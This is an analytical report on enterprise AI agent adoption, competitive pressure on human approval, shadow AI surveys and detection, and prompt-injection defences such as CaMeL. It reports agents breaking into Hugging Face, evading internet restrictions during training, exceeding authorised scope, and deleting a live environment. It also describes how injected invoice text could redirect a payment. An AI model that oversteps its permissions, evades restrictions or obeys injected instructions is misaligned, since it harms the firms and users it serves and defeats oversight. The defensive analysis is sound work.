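Organisations have been slower to move AI from trials to routine use. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders in late 2025, and a quarter of their organisations had moved a significant share of AI experiments into production, according to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026). More than half expected to do so within months. Respondents said security reviews and compliance checks were central to the move, which suggests that many firms had not dropped them to go faster.

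### Profits and cancelled projects

Profits have not kept pace with adoption. In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of respondents reported that AI had some effect on earnings before interest and tax, little changed from 39 per cent a year earlier. This share does not reflect the size of the effect, so a firm whose gain grew from 1 per cent of earnings to 10 per cent would be counted the same way in both years.

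The lack of growth could mean that AI saves most firms little, or that competition makes firms pass their savings on to customers. In the invoice game, if both firms deploy, each earns at best slightly more than before, but a firm that held back would still lose clients. Telling these explanations apart would require data on the prices and market shares of similar firms that did and did not adopt agents, which McKinsey's figures do not provide.

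Forecasts of failure are no better as evidence. In June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. In its announcement, Gartner did not explain how it reached this figure. It cited a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19 per cent said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42 per cent conservatively and 8 per cent not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll was about investment, so it cannot support a cancellation rate. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma also argued that the models of mid-2025 were too immature to pursue complex business goals on their own, but later releases have weakened that argument.

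In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discovered only after incidents in production. This does not update Gartner's earlier forecast, because it counts enterprises rather than projects. An enterprise that reduced one agent's autonomy and kept fifty others would count towards the new figure without having cancelled anything. If the new forecast is right, many firms will impose the limits that the agencies recommend, but only after an incident.

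Neither prediction implies that firms will spend less, because companies can abandon many projects and still spend more on the rest. Gartner (2026) also forecast that spending on AI agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027, more than four times the 2025 figure.

### What early adopters gain

Two studies of software development give a better idea of what a firm might lose by waiting. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure progress in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

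*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Little changed when the order went out, but a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

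Some of the doubling may have had other causes. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed common trends by using coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. In the baseline model, the average gain after adoption was 42 per cent. When the comparison group contained only people who had not yet adopted AI, the gain fell to about 14 or 18 per cent, and neither of these lower figures was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think the lower figures understate a gain that grows over time.

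The conditions were also unusually good. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, and the average developer's monthly bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant. A bank whose payment system dates from the 1990s would probably gain less than this company did.

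Writing more code does not necessarily lead to an equal increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

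Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The apps may be worse, or customers may need time to find them. Either way, the early adopters had not yet won many users by producing more. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies, where faster developers might win contracts.

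Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss between code and releases to the human work in between, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If X is the amount of code, H is the capacity to review it, and each has equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output from a single stage is

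Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Starting from X = H = 1, tripling the code raises output by 24 per cent. Then doubling the code adds only about 1 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26 per cent in total. Once the code has tripled, a 10 per cent increase in review capacity raises output by nearly 10 per cent.

This matters for the agencies' advice because human approval is one of the steps that limits output. While an invoice firm's clerks still type every payment form, having a manager approve each payment slows the firm only slightly. Once an agent fills in the forms in seconds, the manager's approval becomes the main limit on how many invoices the firm can process. Better agents could therefore increase the output a firm gives up by keeping the same permission limits.

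The gains in He and colleagues' study grew with use, and the reason matters to a firm deciding whether to wait. If developers were learning how to work with AI, a firm that starts nine months late will be roughly nine months behind, but if the models were improving, it will get much of the benefit immediately. He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because new models arrived while developers were increasing their use of the tools.

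Both studies compare people who use AI with people who do not. Neither compares the same agent under broad and tight permissions, so their results cannot be used to estimate what a company would lose by following the agencies' advice. A software company, for example, could still let an agent write code while denying it access to customer data or live systems.

### Whether rivals are the reason

Company mandates show that managers want their staff to use AI, but give little evidence of why. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A firm with no competitors might issue the same orders to save on wages. To show that competition influences these decisions, a researcher would need to find that firms become more likely to adopt agents after a competitor does, or at least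 ask managers about their reasons.

The closest evidence is a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision makers by TrendAI, the AI security business of Trend Micro. TrendAI's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67 per cent had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but said that their organisation had overridden them to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. The equivalent share in the Australian results was 19 per cent, according to TrendAI's *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026), which reported them separately.

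These answers are the most direct evidence that some firms set security advice aside partly because of rivals. They don't show how often rivals were decisive, since "competitors and internal demand" combines two motives. Internal demand can exist without competitors, as when a finance department wants its invoices done sooner. It is also unclear whether the one in seven is a share of all respondents (about 530 people) or only of those who had felt pressure (about 350). The respondents were talking about approving AI in general, so somebody who reluctantly approved a chatbot would be counted along with somebody who let an agent make payments.

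In other surveys, respondents say that security and governance concerns have slowed deployment. In a survey by Apono, 98 per cent of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had slowed their organisation's agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7's *Cybersecurity concerns slow AI agent adoption, report finds*. Apono's chief executive, Rom Carmel, told SecurityBrief New Zealand that heads of security "are pressing the brakes". IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026, and 75 per cent said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*.

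TrendAI's and Apono's results can both be true, since a security chief may add a review step to one project and be overruled on another. The wording also makes high percentages easy to reach, because one extra review on one project puts a respondent among Apono's 98 per cent. Both companies have a commercial interest in their findings. TrendAI sells protection to firms that have deployed too fast, and Apono sells the access controls that a cautious firm would want. IBM also sells AI governance software, but it at least surveyed people in charge of AI, who have less reason than security staff to exaggerate the delays that controls cause.

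Vendors have their own reasons to tell customers that other companies are adopting agents. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "every single company" needs a strategy for the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. Nvidia had just launched a set of services for running OpenClaw. His remark is evidence of how vendors create urgency, and it may well influence boards, but it does not show that firms without such a strategy have lost business.

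### What firms let their agents do

The best available figures on a specific permission given to agents come from VentureBeat, a technology news site that surveys its readers. It asked whether organisations let agents change live software or systems without human review if the change passes automated tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share either allowing this for certain changes or building towards it within a year fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August 2026. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

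The share fell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if competition were steadily forcing firms to drop human approval, but the evidence is limited. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, and the two months' surveys used separate groups of volunteers. More of August's respondents had the final say over AI purchases, but this does not explain the fall, because the share fell even further among those decision makers, from 88 to 61 per cent. News in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face may have made firms more careful. Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause.

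The 56 per cent figure is also too high as a measure of how many firms had already given up human review. Only 32 per cent of the organisations with autonomous agents allowed unreviewed changes at the time, and they did so for specific low-risk agents or changes. This is close to the phased deployment that the six agencies describe, if the changes really are low-risk. Automated tests may not be able to show that they are. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61 per cent said that at least once in the previous year an AI agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

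Other surveys suggest that firms often give agents too much freedom. IT Brew's *AI enterprise deployment has governance, security concerns* reports that Kore.ai, which sells agent software, surveyed over 400 IT leaders who run agents. Of these, 82 per cent said that agents were taking consequential actions without proper human oversight. Respondents decided for themselves what "consequential" and "proper" meant. Only 34 per cent of the executives in Okta's survey said that their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents as to staff.

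Carelessness may explain much of this. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, based on a survey of more than 300 security executives, describes organisations whose agents share credentials with broad permissions and whose managers grant access case by case. Fewer than half of the executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. A company that does not know what its agents can do probably did not choose their permissions to match a rival's. Axios cites a Financial Times report that an agent at Amazon Web Services deleted a live environment after a person misconfigured its permissions.

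The study by He and colleagues describes in more detail how a company can give up human approval under pressure of work. Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Towards the end of the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

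This pressure came from inside the company. The target led to more code than people could read, and automation took over some of the reading. Competition may have prompted the chief technology officer's target, but He and colleagues did not study his motives. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, although this measure would miss a security flaw that nobody had noticed. The clerk who approves payments could face the same problem. If her agent prepares three times as many payments, she may stop reading them even though she can still refuse them.

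Competition could also widen agents' permissions through default settings, without any buyer deciding to widen them. A vendor that wants its agent to look impressive in a trial might turn on access to email and files by default. Axios describes Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others hurrying to sell businesses something like OpenClaw. Perplexity presents its agent as more secure than OpenClaw, and Nvidia says its services make OpenClaw safer, so vendors compete partly on security. Competition could therefore make default permissions broader or narrower, and there seems to be no systematic comparison of these products' defaults.

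A direct test of whether rivals force firms to grant agents high-impact permissions would track the permissions that several competing firms grant over time. If one invoice processor let its agents make payments without approval, researchers could see whether its clients' business grew, whether its rivals then stopped requiring approval too, and whether firms in markets with long contracts were slower to follow. Without such a test, the claim is a plausible prediction from a model.

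### Two developers under pressure

The companies that build AI models have made more public decisions about restraint than the firms that buy agents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and, in line with the competition objection, said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

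OpenAI stopped some of its work later that year even though its rivals had not agreed to do the same. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

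OpenAI's decisions show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. They are still consistent with the invoice game, because a firm does better by restricting agents whenever its own expected loss is high enough. A company whose agents had just attacked another business could expect regulators, customers and the press to hold it responsible for the next attack. OpenAI also continued to compete, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, although it no longer promised to do so in its policy.

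Leaders at both companies have since asked for restraint that applies to their rivals too. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced models, and Plumb notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis then supported greater caution. On 29 September, six technology companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. OpenAI said it would resume the paused training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

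A firm that buys agents faces a different choice. Anthropic and OpenAI were deciding whether to train or release a model, a much larger step than requiring a clerk to approve payments. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, whereas a small invoice processor may have only one service to sell. Developers also work under close public scrutiny, and their pauses followed incidents that made headlines worldwide. An invoice processor's clients may never learn that its agents pay without approval, so the firm has less to lose by taking that risk and would gain less from advertising that it requires approval.

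## How common and how costly unsanctioned use is

The displacement objection is strongest if many employees are willing to use unapproved AI tools and those tools do more damage than approved ones. Unsanctioned use is almost certainly common, although estimates from employee surveys range from a fifth of workers to two thirds. The evidence on cost is much weaker, because the best-known figures come only from organisations that had already suffered a breach.

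### What employees admit to

In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a worldwide survey. Canale and Soulis cite its results in their work on detecting unapproved agents. Three companies published their own surveys in 2026. Okta surveyed knowledge workers and executives. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, describes a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed employees of large organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

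| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG 2025, in Canale and Soulis | 48,000 people worldwide | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% of employees |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all recent AI users | Ever using an AI tool without explicit approval | 52% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026, in Janke | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at large companies in four countries | Using AI tools at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
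| Lenovo 2026, in Help Net Security | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations | Using AI outside the influence and governance of the IT department | 20–33% |

The estimates differ largely because the surveys define unapproved use differently. Okta asked whether people had ever "used an AI tool for work WITHOUT explicit approval" from their IT or security team. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023, at a company with no rules about AI, would have to answer yes. Only 24 per cent said they used unapproved tools regularly. Okta also recruited only people who had worked with AI in the previous three months. If three quarters of knowledge workers use AI, as Microsoft and LinkedIn found in 2024, Okta's 52 per cent would amount to 39 per cent of all knowledge workers.

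PagerDuty found the highest share even though its definition is stricter, counting only respondents who believed they were breaking a rule. One reason may be that it surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which are more likely to have such a rule. Janke also describes the 66 per cent as a share of all office professionals in one place and of those who have used AI in another.

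Another of PagerDuty's results is hard to believe. Of the employees who had used AI outside company policy, 48 per cent said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If two thirds of all respondents had broken the policy, nearly a third of the office staff at these companies would have faced formal consequences over AI. Some respondents may have been describing what would happen to someone who broke the policy, rather than what had happened to them.

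Lenovo's figure is probably lower because its report divides the workforce into employees with tools managed by the IT department and employees who rely on consumer services. A clerk who uses the company's Copilot all day and sometimes pastes a paragraph into ChatGPT would probably fall into Lenovo's managed group but count as an unsanctioned user in Okta's survey. Many people seem to work this way. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70 per cent used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 per cent used both.

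A definition of unsanctioned use can also include people who have broken no rule. IBM's *Shadow AI Use Surges as Canadian Workers Outpace Employers in AI Adoption* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of Canadian office workers used AI at work and only 25 per cent relied on enterprise-grade tools. The other 54 per cent are not all unsanctioned users, since an employer may let staff use the free version of a chatbot. An Okta adviser, Richard Wainwright, told Raconteur that ChatGPT could be an unapproved tool at a firm with a Claude subscription, and vice versa.

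None of these surveys separates unsanctioned agents from other unsanctioned AI tools. Okta found that 68 per cent of the knowledge workers it surveyed used agents and 62 per cent used chatbots, but its question about approval covers any AI tool. PagerDuty's questions about sensitive data name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which most office workers know as chatbots. The surveys therefore don't show how many unsanctioned users run an agent, the number that determined whether the ban backfired in the 1,000-employee example.

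The best evidence on that point comes from *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of the organisations, interviewees described unsanctioned use as common, and some put it at 80 or 90 per cent of staff. None reported an unsanctioned agent. Employees were using chatbots to draft, summarise and look things up, though a few had built their own systems for searching documents. Managers may not know about every agent, and some said administrators could install whatever they liked. Still, if most unsanctioned use looked like this in early 2026, the average unsanctioned user could do far less damage than someone who gives an agent their login.

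### Where the 46 per cent comes from

Articles about unsanctioned AI often claim that 46 per cent of employees would keep using their own tools after a ban. An opinion article in TechRadar cites the figure, adds that prohibition "just pushes the behavior underground", and says it is obvious from the data that blanket bans fail.

The 46 per cent figure comes from a survey by Software AG, a German business software company, of 6,000 knowledge workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany between 13 and 25 September 2024. According to the company's white paper, *Chasing Shadows* (2024), 75 per cent of knowledge workers used AI, more than half of those used tools their company had not issued, and half of "these employees" would continue even if their company banned the tools. On this reading, the 46 per cent is a share of the people who already used their own tools, or roughly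 17 per cent of all knowledge workers (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.46).

In its press release of 22 October, Software AG (2024) changed the base for the 46 per cent figure, claiming that half of all employees used such tools and that 46 per cent of employees would refuse to stop. APMdigest's *Half of Employees Use Shadow AI* repeated the 46 per cent as a share of workers. If both numbers described all employees, 92 per cent of users would defy a ban, and SecurityWeek's *The Shadow AI Surge* did report that most users wouldn't stop. The white paper's version is more plausible, because people who don't use their own AI tools can't refuse to give them up.

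In the white paper's version, 54 per cent of users did not say they would carry on after a ban. Taken literally, that means a ban could cut unsanctioned use by about half, which supports bans more than it undermines them. The survey is also a poor test of the displacement objection, because it covered employees who already used their own tools, not those who would leave an approved tool for an unapproved one.

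People also don't always do what they say they would. Respondents had to imagine a ban without knowing whether the company would block the websites, discipline offenders or provide another tool. Because the survey was anonymous, they could say they would defy a ban without facing the risk of being fired for actually doing so. The survey could also underestimate defiance, since an employee who sincerely means to comply may open ChatGPT on her phone when a deadline approaches. Not all stated attitudes support the critics of restriction. In Lenovo's survey, 70 per cent of employees said that stricter policies on how staff can use AI would reassure them, though this is no better a guide to whether they would obey.

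### Employers with and without bans

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of measured use at employers with and without bans, which would be more informative. The closest evidence comes from two of the organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied. The only organisation that reported no unsanctioned use attributed this to blocking all non-approved AI tools early on. Another imposed a blanket ban after giving staff an approved tool, but was among the 26 that still had unsanctioned use.

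The early blocker saw the opposite of what the strongest version of the displacement objection predicts. However, its managers could report only what they had observed, and an employee who photographs her screen with her own phone leaves no trace on the company's network. Interviewees at other organisations feared this, and one said that if bans moved use to personal devices, "we can't see it at all". These are the opinions of experienced people, but most worked for organisations that had chosen to monitor AI use instead of blocking it.

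Approved tools did not eliminate unsanctioned use. Many of the organisations provided one, usually Microsoft Copilot, and interviewees thought it reduced reliance on public chatbots without replacing them. Some staff had started using ChatGPT before any policy existed and kept using it.

Even a large survey could not show whether bans cause unsanctioned use if it covered only one date. If it found more unsanctioned use at companies with bans, the bans might have caused the use, but the companies might equally have imposed them because they discovered that staff were pasting contracts into chatbots. Companies with keen, technically skilled staff might also be more likely both to have unsanctioned use and to write rules about it.

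A ban can also raise the figure by changing what counts as unsanctioned use. Suppose 300 people at a company use ChatGPT, and the company has no rule about it. A survey about broken rules would count none of them. If the company then bans ChatGPT and half of them stop, the next survey would count 150 rule-breakers, even though the ban halved the use of ChatGPT.

The reverse happens when an employer lifts a ban. The TechRadar article says that unauthorised use fell by 89 per cent at a healthcare system that replaced its ban with approved tools, but it names neither the organisation nor a source. If the figure is right, some of the fall may have come from people who kept using the same tool after it was approved.

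To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure the use of particular tools before and after a ban, and over the same period at similar companies without one. They would also have to measure use on personal devices, perhaps through anonymous diaries, because critics of bans expect employees to switch to them.

### What scans and network logs record

Scanning computers avoids relying on what employees admit. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8 per cent of the developers whose machines Snyk scanned had at least one MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server lets an agent use, for example, a browser, a folder of files or a code repository. Of the developers with an MCP server, one in seven had at least one security problem in their setup,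 or about 7 per cent of all the developers scanned.

The scan also found 392 confirmed prompt injections in tool descriptions, the text an agent reads to learn what a tool does. An attacker who controls a connector can therefore put the instruction in the description of a tool that somebody has already installed, instead of emailing it to the accounts clerk's assistant.

But the scan does not measure unsanctioned use. Snyk does not report how many of the connectors employers had approved. It says that MCP servers "may be" outside a company's central inventory, but Canale and Soulis cite this as a finding that they are. The sample also includes early adopters of Snyk's own security product for agents, who may use more of these tools than other developers.

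Developers are unusual in how widely they use agents. The programming-tool maker JetBrains (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90 per cent were using coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026. Finding an agent on a developer's laptop is therefore almost no evidence that she has broken a rule, though it would be stronger evidence on an accounts clerk's laptop.

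Companies can also examine their network traffic. One organisation in the Australian study saw "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT" in its logs. At another, software that watches for confidential data leaving the company raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The number of alerts can exceed the number of employees involved, because one employee who uploads twenty spreadsheets may trigger twenty alerts, and a harmless document can trigger one by mistake.

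Personal accounts are especially hard to detect. A connection to ChatGPT looks much the same from outside whether an employee uses the company's account or her own, so the company has to inspect the contents of the traffic or control the browser to tell them apart. This matters because 80 per cent of the unapproved users in Okta's survey said that using their own accounts was easier. Firms that sell network monitoring can report how often staff use personal accounts on the networks they monitor, but their figures leave out phones on mobile connections and models that run entirely on a laptop, which produce no outside traffic.

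### Telling an agent from ordinary software

Home-made agents are the hardest to find, because an employee can write one in a few dozen lines of code and it has no product name for a scanner to recognise. Canale and Soulis argue that looking for agents by their behaviour cannot work by itself, because ordinary automation also keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer.

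Their argument uses what they call a *behavioural twin*. One script contacts a language model every five seconds and runs commands. Its twin is the same script with the model's address replaced by that of a public library of Python packages. The two scripts start the same processes and make the same pattern of connections, but only the first is an agent. A detector that relies only on this behaviour must therefore flag both scripts or neither. Canale and Soulis leave open the possibility that a detector could find a difference in subtler behaviour, such as the way a model's reply arrives in a stream of small pieces.

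Their own detector, for Windows computers, combines behaviour with identity. It checks whether a program is both connected to a known AI service and running commands, and it looks for installed products and configuration files. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, which contacted AI services with invalid keys and mostly ran harmless commands. They also tested it on nine benign workloads, including three behavioural twins and five ordinary programming tasks, and on three AI components that are not agents on their own, such as an MCP server with no model attached. They ran every test five times on one laptop with an ordinary user's rights, and counted a program as flagged if the detector caught it in most runs.

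| Method | Agents flagged, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Behaviour combined with identity | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software package installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a popular code editor and the Windows desktop. The combined detector made none of these mistakes and found all three AI components.

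Canale and Soulis warn that the perfect score overstates how well their detector works. They had corrected it after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when it is easiest to find. Two of the twelve agents appeared in only three of the five runs. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, the detector found 11 of the 12. The test also included only nine benign workloads. Even if these were a random sample of ordinary software, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

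In separate tests of its limits, the detector missed three agents. One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, one reached its model through an unlisted intermediary server, and one ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

Whether the detector misses an agent depends partly on which company supplies the model. Anthropic's service has its own range of internet addresses, so the detector can recognise a connection to it while the connection is open. OpenAI, Mistral and some others share addresses with unrelated websites. The detector identifies connections to these services from a temporary record that Windows keeps of recently looked-up names, and the entries expire within five minutes. Canale and Soulis left agents connected to four such services for six minutes at a time. The detector identified the connection in 168 of 288 scans, but never after 295 seconds.

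The detector normally scans once an hour, so an agent that kept one connection to OpenAI open all morning would usually escape every scan. An agent that connected to Anthropic on and off appeared in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. At that rate, eight independent scans would have a 98 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.625⁸). Repeated scanning makes up for random misses but not for systematic ones. A company that counted home-made agents this way could therefore conclude that its staff preferred Anthropic's models when they used OpenAI's just as much.

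An employer can therefore enforce a ban on well-known products much more easily than a ban on agents in general. If it blocked everything that behaved like an agent, its developers could not install software packages. It could let only approved programs run, but developers need the Python interpreter, which can also run a home-made agent. Canale and Soulis's detector instead shows users a notice that they must acknowledge. They argue that blocking pushes people towards less visible tools, though they did not test this. The law also limits monitoring. In France, for example, an employer must tell staff about it beforehand and, if it has fifty or more employees, consult the works council.

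Comparing violation counts before and after a ban can also mislead, because the ban may change the share of use that is detected. Suppose 300 employees use unapproved tools and the company's software detects 80 per cent of them, or 240. After a ban, 200 continue, but more of them use their phones and the software detects only 40 per cent, or 80. The company would record a fall of two thirds when use had fallen by one third.

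### What breaches reveal about relative risk

IBM's annual breach studies are the usual source for the cost of unsanctioned AI. Canale and Soulis report that one in five of the breached organisations in the 2025 edition had a breach involving unsanctioned AI, and that those with high levels of it paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. The TechRadar article attributes the same $670,000 figure to another company, Netwrix. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million, so $670,000 is about 15 per cent of that.

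For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. The average cost of a breach rose to $4.99 million, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). The share of security incidents involving unsanctioned AI more than doubled to 43 per cent, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the average cost of those breaches also increased. The larger share could reflect more unsanctioned use, or investigators having learned to look for it.

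Bans are probably not the main cause of these incidents, because 68 per cent of the organisations had no AI governance policy in force. If both percentages refer to the same 602 breaches, at least a quarter of the incidents involving unsanctioned AI happened at organisations without a policy (43 + 68 − 100 = 11, out of 43). This fits the British agency's view that unsanctioned use grows where policies lag behind what staff need. "Unsanctioned" is also a loose term here, because an organisation with no policy may never have decided which tools it approves.

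The $670,000 difference does not show that unsanctioned AI makes breaches more expensive, because organisations that lose track of their employees' AI tools may also be careless about security in other ways, or be in countries where breaches cost more. Breaches at US organisations cost more than twice the global average, and Okta found that 67 per cent of American knowledge workers had used unapproved tools, compared with 31 per cent in France. Suppose a breach costs $10 million in the United States and $4 million elsewhere, whether or not unsanctioned AI is involved. If American organisations made up 25 per cent of the high-use group and 15 per cent of the rest, breaches in the high-use group would still cost $600,000 more on average.

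Even a reliable cost difference would not show how the risk from an unsanctioned user compares with the risk from an approved one. Risk depends on how often breaches happen as well as what they cost, and IBM studies only organisations that have had a breach. IBM also compares costs between whole organisations with more and less unsanctioned use. It does not separate the losses caused by unsanctioned users from those caused by approved users, or divide either by the number of users.

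Comparing two of the 2026 figures does not give the relative risk of unsanctioned use. Unsanctioned AI was involved in 43 per cent of incidents, and about 20 per cent of organisations reported an incident involving an AI model or application. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2.2, or about 1.3 if public tools have more users than employer-provided ones in the ratio of 70 to 42 from the Melbourne and KPMG survey. But the 20 per cent includes attacks on AI systems that organisations run for their customers, some incidents may belong to both groups, and neither figure covers an employee who leaks a contract through an approved chatbot without anyone attacking it.

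In Okta's survey, 39 per cent of workers who had used unapproved AI had shared confidential company documents with an AI tool in the previous six months, compared with 29 per cent of all workers surveyed. These figures imply a rate of about 18 per cent among workers who had never used an unapproved tool, so the unapproved users were roughly twice as likely to have shared such documents. The figures for login details and passwords imply that they were at least 1.7 times as likely to have shared those. But Okta asked what people had shared with any AI tool, so some of the documents may have gone into approved ones. People who use unapproved tools may also use AI more, in which case moving them to an approved tool would not stop them from sharing passwords with it.

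Harm from unsanctioned chatbots was modest at the Australian organisations. Interviewees described uploads of engineering drawings, commercially confidential material and, in one case, code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. They reported no major incident, and one described what they had found as "real benign stuff". This suggests that a typical unsanctioned chatbot user does an employer little harm, but rare disasters could easily be missing from so few organisations. If the 26 with unsanctioned use were a random sample, up to about 11 per cent of similar organisations could still have had a major incident over the same period. None of the 26 had found an unsanctioned agent, so their experience doesn't show what happens when an employee gives an agent her login.

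## Experiments on what permission limits cost

The less an approved assistant can do, the more attractive the alternatives become, such as a rival firm's less restricted agent or one an employee sets up herself. In the example of the company with 1,000 employees, a permission limit was the best policy only if it drove few people to unsanctioned tools. Nobody seems to have measured how many people a real limit drives away, but researchers have measured how many tasks agents can still complete under limits and how well people cope with approving an agent's actions.

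### How CaMeL would handle an invoice

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence that limits the harm if a model obeys injected instructions. Many other defences try to make the model ignore them. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two models, a privileged one that can use tools and a quarantined one that has no tools and reads all the outside text.

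Suppose the accounts clerk asks her assistant to pay today's invoices. Following the account of CaMeL that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the work would go like this:

1. The privileged model sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, finds the supplier, amount and account number in each invoice, and pays.
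2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs something from an email, it gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The software records where each value came from, and before every tool call it checks the call against the company's rules.

If an email contains an instruction in white text to forward the company's contracts, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding contracts and the quarantined model can't add one. But if the white text contains a new account number, the quarantined model may return that number, and the program will send the money there because its plan already included a payment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this limit for two-model designs in general, where an injection can't add an action but can make the plan use a wrong answer.

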